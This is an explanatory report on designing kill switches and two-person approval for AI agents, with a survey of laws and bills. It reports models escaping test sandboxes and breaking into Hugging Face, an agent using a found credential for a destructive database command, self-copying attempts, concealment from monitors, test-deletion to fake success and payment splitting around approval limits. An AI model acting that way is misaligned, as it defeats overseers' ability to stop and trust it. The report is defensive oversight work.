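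### Taking away the agent's ability to act

Killing the agent's program is often the least effective way to stop the agent. Many companies run their software under a supervisor program that restarts any program that stops, a kind of automatic restart that ISO 13850 forbids. The agent may also have scheduled jobs to run later or started scripts that run without it. To make the stop last, the company has to keep the supervisor from restarting the agent, and find and cancel those jobs and scripts.

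The main point of the NCSC's August advice on stopping is that organisations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'". Turner reports that this may require ending the agent's process, quickly restricting network access and cutting the agent's link to the infrastructure that runs its model. Cutting that link prevents new decisions but leaves existing scripts running, while ending the process may leave a request to the model half finished. A company that does all three doesn't have to know in advance which part is misbehaving.

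Revoking an agent's credentials matters more than stopping its process, because a bank or a database responds to whoever holds a valid credential. The NCSC includes passwords for software services, login keys and open sessions in an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything it could damage. All of them need revoking, and the agent may hold others its owners don't know about. Data Centre Solutions' *Stopping AI agents from running riot* describes the PocketOS incident, in which an agent found a credential with excessive permissions in an unrelated file, used it to enter a live database and ran a destructive command. Revoking only the credentials assigned to that agent would not have disabled the one it found.

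Revocation can also be slow to take effect. Some services check a credential's signature and expiry time without asking the issuer whether it has been revoked, so they will accept a revoked credential until it expires. A better design keeps credentials away from the agent. The agent sends its requests to a proxy, an intermediate server that adds the credential and passes each request on. The company can then cut off the agent's access at a single point that it controls, and the agent has no credential to copy. The NCSC suggests this arrangement, and NVIDIA gives developers similar advice.

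Cutting an agent's network access contains it even when nobody has a full list of its credentials. The NCSC advises blocking all connections by default and permitting only the necessary ones. Its four-level scale runs from unrestricted access to no outside access, with the model hosted on site. An agent limited to a short list of permitted connections is much easier to isolate than one that can reach the whole internet.

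The barrier itself can fail. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the configuration of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they run, and escape. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's account as reported by Gulf News, models in a cybersecurity test bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These were research models with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary business agent would escape. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports a government-backed assessment from the same month that found 19 instances, in 10 test runs, of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. If an agent can leave the sandbox, the company also needs a way to cut it off that doesn't depend on the sandbox.

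A network cut can also cut off the monitoring that would show whether the stop worked, and disconnect the reactor from the software that runs it. Before relying on one, the plant's engineers should check which connections it removes and keep a separate line for monitoring and for whatever takes over.

An agent may start other agents to work in parallel, each of which may have its own program, credentials and tasks. To stop them all, the company needs to know which agent started which. ACGP requires each record of an agent's work to name its immediate parent where that is known, which would let an operator trace all the related agents from any one of them. But it leaves the details of delegation between different systems to optional extensions, so the operator may be unable to trace agents beyond the point where a task passes to another company's software. A more robust approach, which NVIDIA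 recommends for coding agents, is to run everything an agent starts inside the same sandbox, so that stopping the sandbox stops everything in it. IT Brew quotes an executive at DigiCert, a security company, who recommends listing all agents and dividing them into small groups with their own identities, so that the company can stop one group without stopping the rest.

### How much the agent does before the stop takes hold

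Every part of a stop takes time, and a fast agent can do a lot of damage in that time. A simple formula gives the size of it:

**actions completed = rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time) + actions in flight**

Detection time runs from when the first bad action takes effect until someone or something notices. Decision time is how long a person takes to order the stop. Propagation time is how long the order takes to reach every part that has to obey it. Actions in flight are those the agent has sent but that have not yet taken effect. The formula assumes nobody can recall them.

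Suppose a fault makes the payment agent send five payments a second to the wrong account. An alarm sounds after 20 seconds, the operator takes 10 seconds to decide, the stop order takes 2 seconds to spread, and 40 payments are already in flight. The total is 5 × (20 + 10 + 2) + 40 = 200 misdirected payments. Few people could read an alarm and decide to stop a company's payments in 10 seconds.

The same sum shows which improvements are worth paying for.

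| Change to the example | Payments completed |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| A tripwire gives the order, with no human decision | 150 |
| A limit holds the agent to one payment a second | 40 |
| The bank accepts revoked credentials for another 15 minutes | 4,700 |
| The person on call takes 30 minutes to decide | 9,150 |

A limit of one payment a second also cuts the payments in flight from 40 to 8, because each payment still takes eight seconds to reach the bank. The 30-minute figure comes from OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts. According to Gulf News, OpenAI says the activity in question should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. That may be reasonable for research work that people can undo, but it would be far too slow for a payment agent.

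Limiting what the agent can do reduces losses more than speeding up the operator's response. If the average payment is 1,000 dollars, the 200 payments total 200,000 dollars. A cap of 5,000 dollars a day, like the one in ACGP's sample configuration, limits the loss to that amount a day however long the operator takes, as long as the payment service enforces the cap and the agent can't change it. The number of payments that go through also depends on where they are counted. A tripwire that fires when the twentieth payment reaches the bank allows about 70, because 10 more arrive during propagation and 40 are in flight. A gateway that counts payments as the agent sends them and blocks the twenty-first allows 20.

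The formula assumes a steady rate, but an agent can raise the rate by starting helpers. If it starts copies of itself so that the number sending payments doubles every 10 seconds, they send about 590 payments in the 32 seconds before the stop takes effect, instead of 160, not counting any in flight. Capping the number of helpers an agent may start prevents most of that growth.

Stopping the agent does not cancel instructions that other systems have already accepted. An opinion piece in Gulf News points out that the company would have to find out whether each payment was pending, completed or still possible to stop, and that halting changes to customer records does not correct those already made. Companies can prepare for this by adding a delay. If the payment service holds each transfer for 10 minutes, and the alarm monitors the queue instead of the bank statement, the operator can cancel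 all 200 payments. This also delays genuine payments, including the one for emergency coolant. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, similarly puts resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

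### Checking that the agent has stopped, and starting it again

A monitor that shows no activity after the stop doesn't prove that the agent has stopped. The network cut may have disconnected the monitor, or, as Gulf News warns, connected services may still be working through earlier instructions. The operator therefore has to check the systems the agent acts on, by asking the bank whether it has accepted anything from the agent since the stop, reading the valve positions from the valves' own sensors, and looking for login attempts on the credential server. A login attempt after the stop means that some part of the agent is still running.

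After triggering the kill switch, the company should watch for activity for at least one full cycle of the agent's least frequent routine task, and check the scheduled jobs by hand. If the agent normally checks for mail every hour, five minutes without activity is little evidence that it has stopped.

ISO 13850's rules for restarting apply almost directly to AI agents. The company should find out why the stop happened before lifting it, and the agent should then stay off until someone gives a separate command to start it. The 2006 edition also allows a reset only at the place where someone triggered the stop, so on a factory floor the person resetting the machine can likely see what is wrong with it. A software stop can be triggered from anywhere, so a reasonable substitute is to require whoever lifts it to read and sign off the report written by the person who ordered it.

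Restarting an agent is harder than restarting a lathe because the agent has memory. If a fraudulent email persuaded the agent that the stranger's account was a supplier, and the agent saved that belief in its notes, the fault will return after a restart. Before restarting the agent, the company needs to reconcile unfinished work, because an agent that doesn't know which payments went through may send some of them twice. The company should then start the agent with notes from before the incident, new credentials and a low limit on payments, and raise the limit as the agent shows that it is working correctly.

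### When someone else holds the switch

Most companies control only part of the equipment that an agent depends on. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, November 2026) sorts stops by the level at which they act, from chips and buildings up to software and networks. The owner of each level can technically carry out a stop, and may not be the developer or owner of the AI. Stops at each level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

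The company running the payment agent could stop its own program in seconds. The model provider could block the company's account, the cloud firm could shut down the server, and the bank could refuse the payments. If the company's controls fail, it has to phone one of the others, convince them that the request is genuine and wait. At five payments a second, the agent would make 9,000 payments during a half-hour call. It would be wise to agree emergency contacts and a way of proving identity with each of them beforehand, and to test the arrangement with the bank in particular, since the bank can stop the loss even if nobody can find the agent.

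Feldgoise and colleagues argue that the kind of incident should determine the kind of stop. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider can block the criminal's address, restrict their account or block the software they use to run the model as an agent. If an agent has escaped without the company running it knowing, several broader stops may have to work together, and their owners would have to coordinate more. They suggest that anyone ordering a stop should ask where the incident is coming from, which mechanism or combination would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked.

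A narrow stop requires finding out where the agent is running, which takes time and increases exposure. A broad stop needs less information. Someone who knows only that the agent is somewhere in a data centre can stop it by cutting the site's power, but this also stops every other customer's work. Information gathered before an incident, such as an up-to-date list of where each agent runs, lets a company use a narrower stop. The least disruptive stop that would probably work is a sound choice when the agent is slow and the damage reversible, but with a fast agent and irreversible damage, it makes more sense to stop broadly and restore service afterwards.

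*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists physical controls that authorities could place in data centres, including kill switches on chips and limits on the connections between them. It also proposes defining measurable AI capabilities, such as self-replication, that would trigger a response. The physical controls apply only to machines that authorities can find. Gulf News notes that the original provider cannot control copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run themselves. The head of one agent-monitoring company told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet worldwide.

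Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop an AI system designed to evade them. A company's tests of its own switch can show that it stops a faulty agent, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop one that hides copies of itself or behaves well during tests.

### When stopping is the hazard

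ISO 13850 excludes machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Several of the systems that people most want to be able to stop belong in that group. If an autopilot switches off without warning, the pilots have to take over a flight they may not have been following. If the software that sets a patient's drug infusion stops, and the pump stops with it, the drug level falls. Supply on an electricity grid has to match demand every second, so stopping a control system because of a software fault can cause a power cut.

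Designers handle this with degraded modes, in which a system gives up its advanced functions but keeps its essential one. When an Airbus airliner loses certain sensors or computers in flight, its flight controls drop to simpler modes with fewer automatic protections, and the pilots keep flying. In a degraded mode for an AI agent, the kill switch removes the agent's authority and hands its task to a simpler system.

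| What the agent does | What could happen if everything goes off | A possible degraded mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pays suppliers | Bills go unpaid for some hours | New payments wait for a person |
| Cools a reactor | The reaction runs away | A fixed controller returns the cooling to a preset value |
| Sets a drug infusion | The patient's drug level falls | The pump runs at the last rate a nurse confirmed, and sounds an alarm |
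| Adjusts power stations' output | Supply and demand drift apart | Each generator's own governor responds to frequency while staff set output by hand |

One agent may therefore need different stops for different jobs. The company in the example should revoke the agent's payment credentials at once, as in category 0, but end its control of the valves in something closer to category 1, with the fixed controller running before the agent hands over. A single button can still trigger both stops if the engineers have worked out the sequence.

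Holding the last setting is the simplest degraded mode, but it can be dangerous. If the agent was overheating the reactor when the operator stopped it, freezing the valves in place continues the overheating. The held setting has to be one that engineers judged safe beforehand, or the last one that a person confirmed. The fallback controller also has to be independent of the agent. If it takes its readings from the sensor that caused the agent's error, it will make the same mistake, and if it is on the far side of the network cut, it can't control the reactor.

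Degraded modes also work only for a limited time. The fixed controller may hold the reactor steady for an hour but not through a change in the raw material, and staff who set generators by hand will tire. Each mode needs a time limit and a fallback for when it expires, which for the reactor is the plant's independent shutdown system. If the agent has handled the valves for three years, the operators who are supposed to take over may have forgotten how. The only reliable way to find out is to switch the agent off on purpose every few months and see how well they run the plant, which also tests the kill switch.

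A company can restrict an agent without shutting it down. It can slow the agent, let it propose actions but not carry them out, or take away one tool. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require throttling and suspension as well as shutdown, according to TechTarget. People use these smaller steps sooner. An operator whose only button shuts down the plant will want to be very sure before pressing it, and an agent making five payments a second will make 300 more for each minute the operator waits. If the first button only holds new payments for review, the operator has little reason to wait.

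## Stop requirements in law, and the proof regulators ask for

The law already requires a way to stop fast or dangerous machines in securities trading, rocket launches and airliners, and lawmakers who want a kill switch for AI can study all three. Regulators in each industry had to decide what proof to accept that the stop works. Financial regulators mostly settled for a yearly report by the firm itself, while the regulator of rocket launches set a numerical reliability requirement.

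### Trading firms assess their own kill switches

Since January 2018, Article 12 of the EU regulation RTS 6 has required any investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader, desk or client sent each order, so that it can withdraw one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. Completed trades still stand. A companion regulation, RTS 7, requires trading venues to have their own kill function, which a firm can ask them to use if it cannot delete its orders itself.

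RTS 6 relies on firms to provide their own proof. Each year, a firm's risk staff assess its systems and write a validation report, which senior management approves. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does at any time. RTS 6 sets no failure rate and does not require an outside observer for the test. In a 2025 review of algorithmic trading controls, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found weaknesses in some firms' self-assessments and documentation.

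American regulators put more weight on blocking bad orders before they leave the firm. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to have automatic controls that reject duplicate orders, orders above preset credit limits, and orders with implausible prices or sizes. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

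Knight Capital was subject to that rule when its software failed in 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and an old, unused function on that server started running again. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, resulting in over 4 million trades and a loss of more than 460 million dollars. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but staff did not treat them as alarms.

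Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, so its engineers searched for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers misbehave too. Disconnecting the system from the market before diagnosing the fault would have cost Knight some ordinary business, but far less than 10 million dollars a minute. The SEC also faulted the chief executive's annual certificate for not stating that Knight's controls complied with the rule.

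Automatic limits can also stop only part of a mistaken order. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion, but the other $189 billion reached a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. A yearly self-assessment can confirm that limits exist without revealing that they are far too loose.

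### Rocket launches need a reliability figure

A rocket that veers off course can reach a town within a minute or two, so many rockets carry a flight termination system, which destroys the vehicle or cuts its thrust. Like DO-178C, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the level by severity, which it measures here as the average number of casualties expected if a given failure happened. Above 0.01 expected casualties, section 450.145 of its launch rules requires the onboard part of the system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence, with "commensurate design, analysis, and testing". Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less demanding rule applies.

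The reliability figure implies a number of trials. If a device works with probability R each time, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is R multiplied by itself n times. To claim reliability R with confidence C, testers need enough trials that a device no better than R would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − C. That gives:

**n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)**

To show 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure, the same number as for a SIL 3 kill switch. If one trial fails, they need about 4,740 in total.

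Destroying 2,995 rockets to demonstrate a reliability of 0.999 would be too expensive, so the FAA also accepts analysis and component tests. Suppose a rocket carries two identical destruct chains, either of which can destroy it. If the chains fail independently, each needs a reliability of only about 0.968 for the pair to reach 0.999, and 94 failure-free trials of one chain would show that at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers can also test batteries, receivers and detonators separately, under more heat and vibration than they will meet in flight. The lower number of trials is not valid if a shared fault, such as the failure of one battery that feeds both chains, could disable both, so engineers have to check the design for such faults.

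Testers also have to define success correctly. On the first full Starship test flight, in April 2023, the onboard system fired its charges as designed, but the rocket took about 40 seconds longer than expected to break up. SpaceX then strengthened the system and qualified it again. A test that only checked whether the charges fired would have missed the problem. Similarly, an agent's kill switch should pass a test only if the bank refuses the agent's next payment.

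A software company could run 2,995 kill-switch trials in about 50 hours, at one a minute, without destroying anything. The trials would still have to resemble real emergencies, for example with a slow network and some helper agents already running.

### Airliners must hand over smoothly

The US rule on airliner autopilots, 14 CFR 25.1329, requires a quick-disconnect control for each pilot on the control wheel or its equivalent, within reach while flying. Either pilot can use it without the other's agreement. In normal conditions, disconnecting the autopilot must cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path, and a distinctive visible and audible warning must alert the pilots that it is off. Under the general safety rule for aircraft systems, the manufacturer must also assess the effects of a failed disconnect, with stronger proof required for more severe effects. RTS 6 has no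 equivalent of the requirements for a smooth handover and a warning because a trading firm can usually stop trading without anyone taking over the controls.

An autopilot's disconnect control stops only the functions connected to it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a separate function called MCAS, which operated only when the autopilot was off, pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. To keep MCAS from activating again, pilots had to use another pair of switches, which also disabled the electric motor they would normally use to correct the aircraft's trim. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A company that fits an agent with a stop button needs to list every automatic function that can act on the same equipment and check which ones the button leaves running.

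### The EU AI Act's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must halt in a safe state, which may not require switching it off. Article 14(5) adds a two-person check for certain biometric systems.

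The Act qualifies the duty with "as appropriate and proportionate", and it sets no stopping time or failure rate. A provider must test its system and describe the oversight measures in its technical documentation. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, much as a trading firm does under RTS 6. An agent that pays a company's suppliers does not obviously fall under any listed use. The reactor agent would most likely come under the Act only if it counted as a safety component of a regulated product. The Act therefore might not require a stop button for either agent.

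The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

A standard could specify what Article 14 leaves open. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The work fell behind schedule, and in October 2025 the two bodies agreed on measures to speed it up, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Until a standard is in place, each provider must decide for itself how fast a stop must be and how to test it.

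### What the American bills would require

The U.S. Congress began discussing kill switches after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity.

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July. The text dated 13 July, which Lieu's office published, covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

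Such a company would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. Within 15 days of learning of a "covered incident", it would have to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. Covered incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least 10 people or causes at least 100 million dollars of damage
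- concealment by the AI of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which the bill defines as the AI pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The definition of loss of control is very broad. Read literally, it could include a mere nuisance, such as a coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work.

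After determining that a covered incident has occurred, the homeland security secretary could order the company to act, including by shutting the system down. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a power over models "that the government deems too dangerous", but under the bill's text, danger alone would not be enough without an incident. The company would carry out the order. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the government would have no direct means of shutting the system down.

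The company would also have to preserve the model's weights (its learned numbers) and operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this through audits, operating data or inspections. Defying an order could cost up to 20 million dollars a day, and other violations up to 2 million. At the higher rate, a company that earned the minimum 500 million dollars a year from its model would lose a year's revenue in 25 days.

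Verification comes only after an order. The print does not require a company to test its shutdown beforehand, measure how long it takes or let an outsider watch, so the first full test could come during an emergency. The department could add a testing duty when it writes the detailed rules, but the bill does not require it to. The timetable is also awkward, because the rules are due 90 days after enactment, while the department's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down are not due until 180 days after enactment.

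According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The original version of a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas that include third-party audits. One of its sponsors has since circulated a summary under which states could keep more protective laws. It is still undecided whether the federal government, the states or neither will require developers to provide proof.

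The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast notes that covered incidents must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the agents got out of that environment. The revenue test would be a harder obstacle to coverage. If each model counts as a separate technology, even a newly released one would have earned nothing in the previous year, and the bill would miss the newest models when people know least about them. The department could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year afterward.

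The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch and would let the developer decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action further.

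The Stop Rogue AI Act deals with the organisations that run agents, so it comes closest to the company in the example. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 9 September. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards on how to find every agent on a network, verify who built and runs it, monitor it, and revoke its access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents, while other companies would receive guidance. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the standards should also cover how to evaluate agents' security and reliability and keep tamper-proof logs.

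A much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also inspect powerful models before release, and companies would need its approval to deploy them. Approval would require advance proof of the model's general safety more than of any particular switch. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House and Senate versions went to committee.

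None of these bills had become law by late November 2026. Lieu's was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and he wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it lapses, he could reintroduce it in the new Democratic House, where he will join the leadership as caucus chair. Sanders intends to revive his bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

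### California and the United Kingdom

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that his office presented as a way to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". Feldgoise and colleagues list it, alongside Lieu's bill, among recent proposals to require kill switches. However, the quoted wording does not require companies to install a switch or specify who would control it.

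*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same week. A British switch would do little about a model running in an American data centre. But it could still stop British companies' agents and services that rely on British servers, and most everyday failures of the kind in the payment example would be local.

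### Who may stop what, and on what proof

The older rules and the new proposals compare as follows.

| Rule or bill | Who may order a stop | What must stop | Proof required in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6, Article 12 | The trading firm | Unexecuted orders | Yearly self-assessment with a stress test |
| Rule 15c3-5 | The broker, mainly through automatic limits | Orders beyond the limits | Yearly certificate from the chief executive |
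| FAA launch rules, strictest level | The launch operator or onboard software | The rocket's flight | Reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence |
| 14 CFR 25.1329 | Either pilot | Autopilot and automatic thrust | Assessment of a failed disconnect |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | A high-risk AI system | Documented assessment, usually by the provider |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, or the homeland security secretary after an incident | A model, or some users' access to it | None |
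| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | An advanced model | None in its sponsor's description |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation running the agent | An agent's access and actions | Standards on evaluating agents, binding mainly in federal use |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | Systems it judges dangerous | Government approval before deployment |

The launch rules require the most demanding proof, but the stop they cover has a simple purpose, which is to keep the rocket from reaching people. An AI model may have millions of users doing unrelated things, so regulators would first have to agree on what counts as a successful stop. They could still easily require a yearly drill in which a company cuts off a test model under heavy load, records how long the last request takes to finish, and reports the result to the department. That would be weak proof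 by the FAA's standard, but better than leaving the stop untested.

### Objections to the bills

A shutdown could hurt people who rely on the model for ordinary work. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of business continuity. If the government ordered the reactor agent's underlying model offline, the agent would stop making decisions at once, whether or not it was at fault. Lieu's bill would partly address this by having the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure and graduated steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving services to an earlier version.

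The infrastructure provision requires the department to weigh the harm a stop could cause when it writes the rules on what companies must be able to do, but not when it orders a stop. An order need only be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Adding the harm from the stop to that test would be a small change and would deal with much of the objection.

A Reed Smith lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold, and says some customers are already adding similar provisions to their contracts with AI vendors. A contract can't keep a model running against a government order, but it can require the vendor to give notice and provide a fallback.

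Another objection is that a developer's switch cannot reach copies that strangers have downloaded or that a model has made of itself. Semafor reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves across the internet. Lieu's answer, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), is that closed-weight models, which developers keep on their own servers, are the ones already carrying out unauthorised hacks. This is a good reason to start with closed models, since a switch that works on most of the dangerous systems is worth having even if it fails on some. But stopping a copy that has already escaped would need the cooperation of whoever owns the machines it runs on, and the bill gives the department no power to order them to act unless they are covered companies.

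Critics also worry about who would control the kill switch. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls it "the catch" that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. A future administration could misuse it too, for example by using the broad definition of loss of control to shut down a company it dislikes. It could also order the company to suspend particular users, because orders may include account suspensions.

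The bill requires the secretary to report each order to Congress, and it lets the company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But reconsideration does not suspend the order, and if the department fails to answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The officials whom the secretary must consult cannot veto an order, and all of them serve the same president. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders. It makes sense to let the government act before a court rules, because an emergency may be over within five days. If orders expired automatically after, say, two weeks unless a judge extended them, the government could still act quickly, and the damage from a bad decision would be limited.

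DW raises the opposite worry, that even if the bill succeeds, it will leave the government too dependent on the cooperation of profit-driven private companies. The fines and inspections give the companies strong reasons to obey an order, but the secretary first has to learn of the incident, and the company has 15 days to report it. At five payments a second, the agent in the example would make almost 6.5 million payments in that time. In a fast failure, the company's own staff would have to use the switch long before any official heard about it.

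## The two-person rule: how it is enforced and how much it helps

The two-person rule is meant to prevent an agent from doing something wrong, whereas a kill switch limits the damage after the agent has started. How much the second person helps depends mainly on whether they judge the request independently, and studies of people checking each other's work suggest that they often don't.

### From bank safes to missile silos

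The two-person rule, familiar from films in which two officers turn keys to launch a missile, began as a way to protect money. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from Sandia National Laboratories, describes gold that the South-Eastern Railway Company carried from London towards Paris in 1855. Each safe had two locks, and the company kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone so that nobody could open a safe on the train. A thief still stole the gold. A railway employee gave him a wax impression of one key, and he took an impression of the other after finding it in an unlocked cupboard.

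The earliest trace of the two-person rule that Pedersen found in nuclear weapons handling is a 1962 White House memorandum about coded locks that would, among other things, protect the weapons from "an individual psychotic". On some of these locks, one person set half the code and another set the rest.

The military later became stricter about who could count as the second person. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) aims to ensure that nobody acting alone can perform an incorrect act on a nuclear weapon. The Air Force designates "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. According to Pedersen, each of them must also know the task and be able to detect a wrong act quickly, a requirement that a 1979 report for the Navy did not mention. By that standard, an accountant couldn't be the second approver for a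 change to a reactor's cooling unless she knew which temperatures were dangerous.

The rule works best against one dishonest or mistaken insider, and much less well against someone who can coerce or deceive both people. In 1983, an employee told robbers which two guards at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow held the keys and combinations to the vault, and the robbers forced both to cooperate by pouring a flammable liquid over them. In 2004, a gang in Northern Ireland held hostage the families of two Northern Bank officials who both had vault keys, and stole £26.5 million. An attacker who wants money from a company's payment agent would more likely trick both approvers by email than threaten them.

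US federal agencies take their definition of the two-person rule from control AC-3(2) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Under "dual authorization, also known as two-person control", the organisation chooses certain commands that a system carries out only if two authorised individuals approve. NIST describes the control as a way to reduce insider risk and suggests rotating the duty so that approvers have less chance to collude. Rotation also makes it harder for an outsider to work out whom to threaten or deceive.

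NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. An older wording, reproduced by the security company Tenable, says more firmly that organisations do not require it in such cases. STIG Viewer (2013), a site that republishes US Defense Department security rules, explains that the second approval may come too late. The Air Force instruction lets people break the rule when an emergency immediately threatens personnel or the security of a weapon. The company in the running example could therefore require two people for large payments but not for opening a cooling valve, and never for stopping the agent. IEC 62443-3-3, the security standard for industrial control systems, requires dual approval only at its highest security level.

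### Enforcing the rule on an agent

Say the agent wants to pay a supplier 400,000 dollars, and the company requires two people for anything above 10,000. A sound system would handle the request in six steps:

1. The payment service classifies the request and finds that it needs two approvals.
2. It freezes the exact amount, currency, account number and date, and computes a fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if any character changes.
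3. It shows both approvers the frozen details and the evidence, such as the invoice, the order and the account the company paid last time.
4. Each approver signs the fingerprint with a key that nobody else holds.
5. If both signatures don't arrive within a set time, the request lapses.
6. The payment service recomputes the fingerprint from the payment it is about to send, checks both signatures against it, and pays once.

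Classification fails if the agent can split the action. Forty-one payments of less than 10,000 dollars would move the whole 400,000 without anyone's approval. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to evade the rule, since a supplier might bill in instalments. The company can limit the total paid to each supplier over a month, but a fraud spread across several accounts would still get through. It can also limit the total of all payments, but an agent that makes several hundred transfers a day would reach any useful limit on an ordinary morning. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies limits on combined actions as one of the two main gaps that nobody has closed. A company would probably need limits on both totals, set loosely enough for normal business, and some splitting will still get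 past them.

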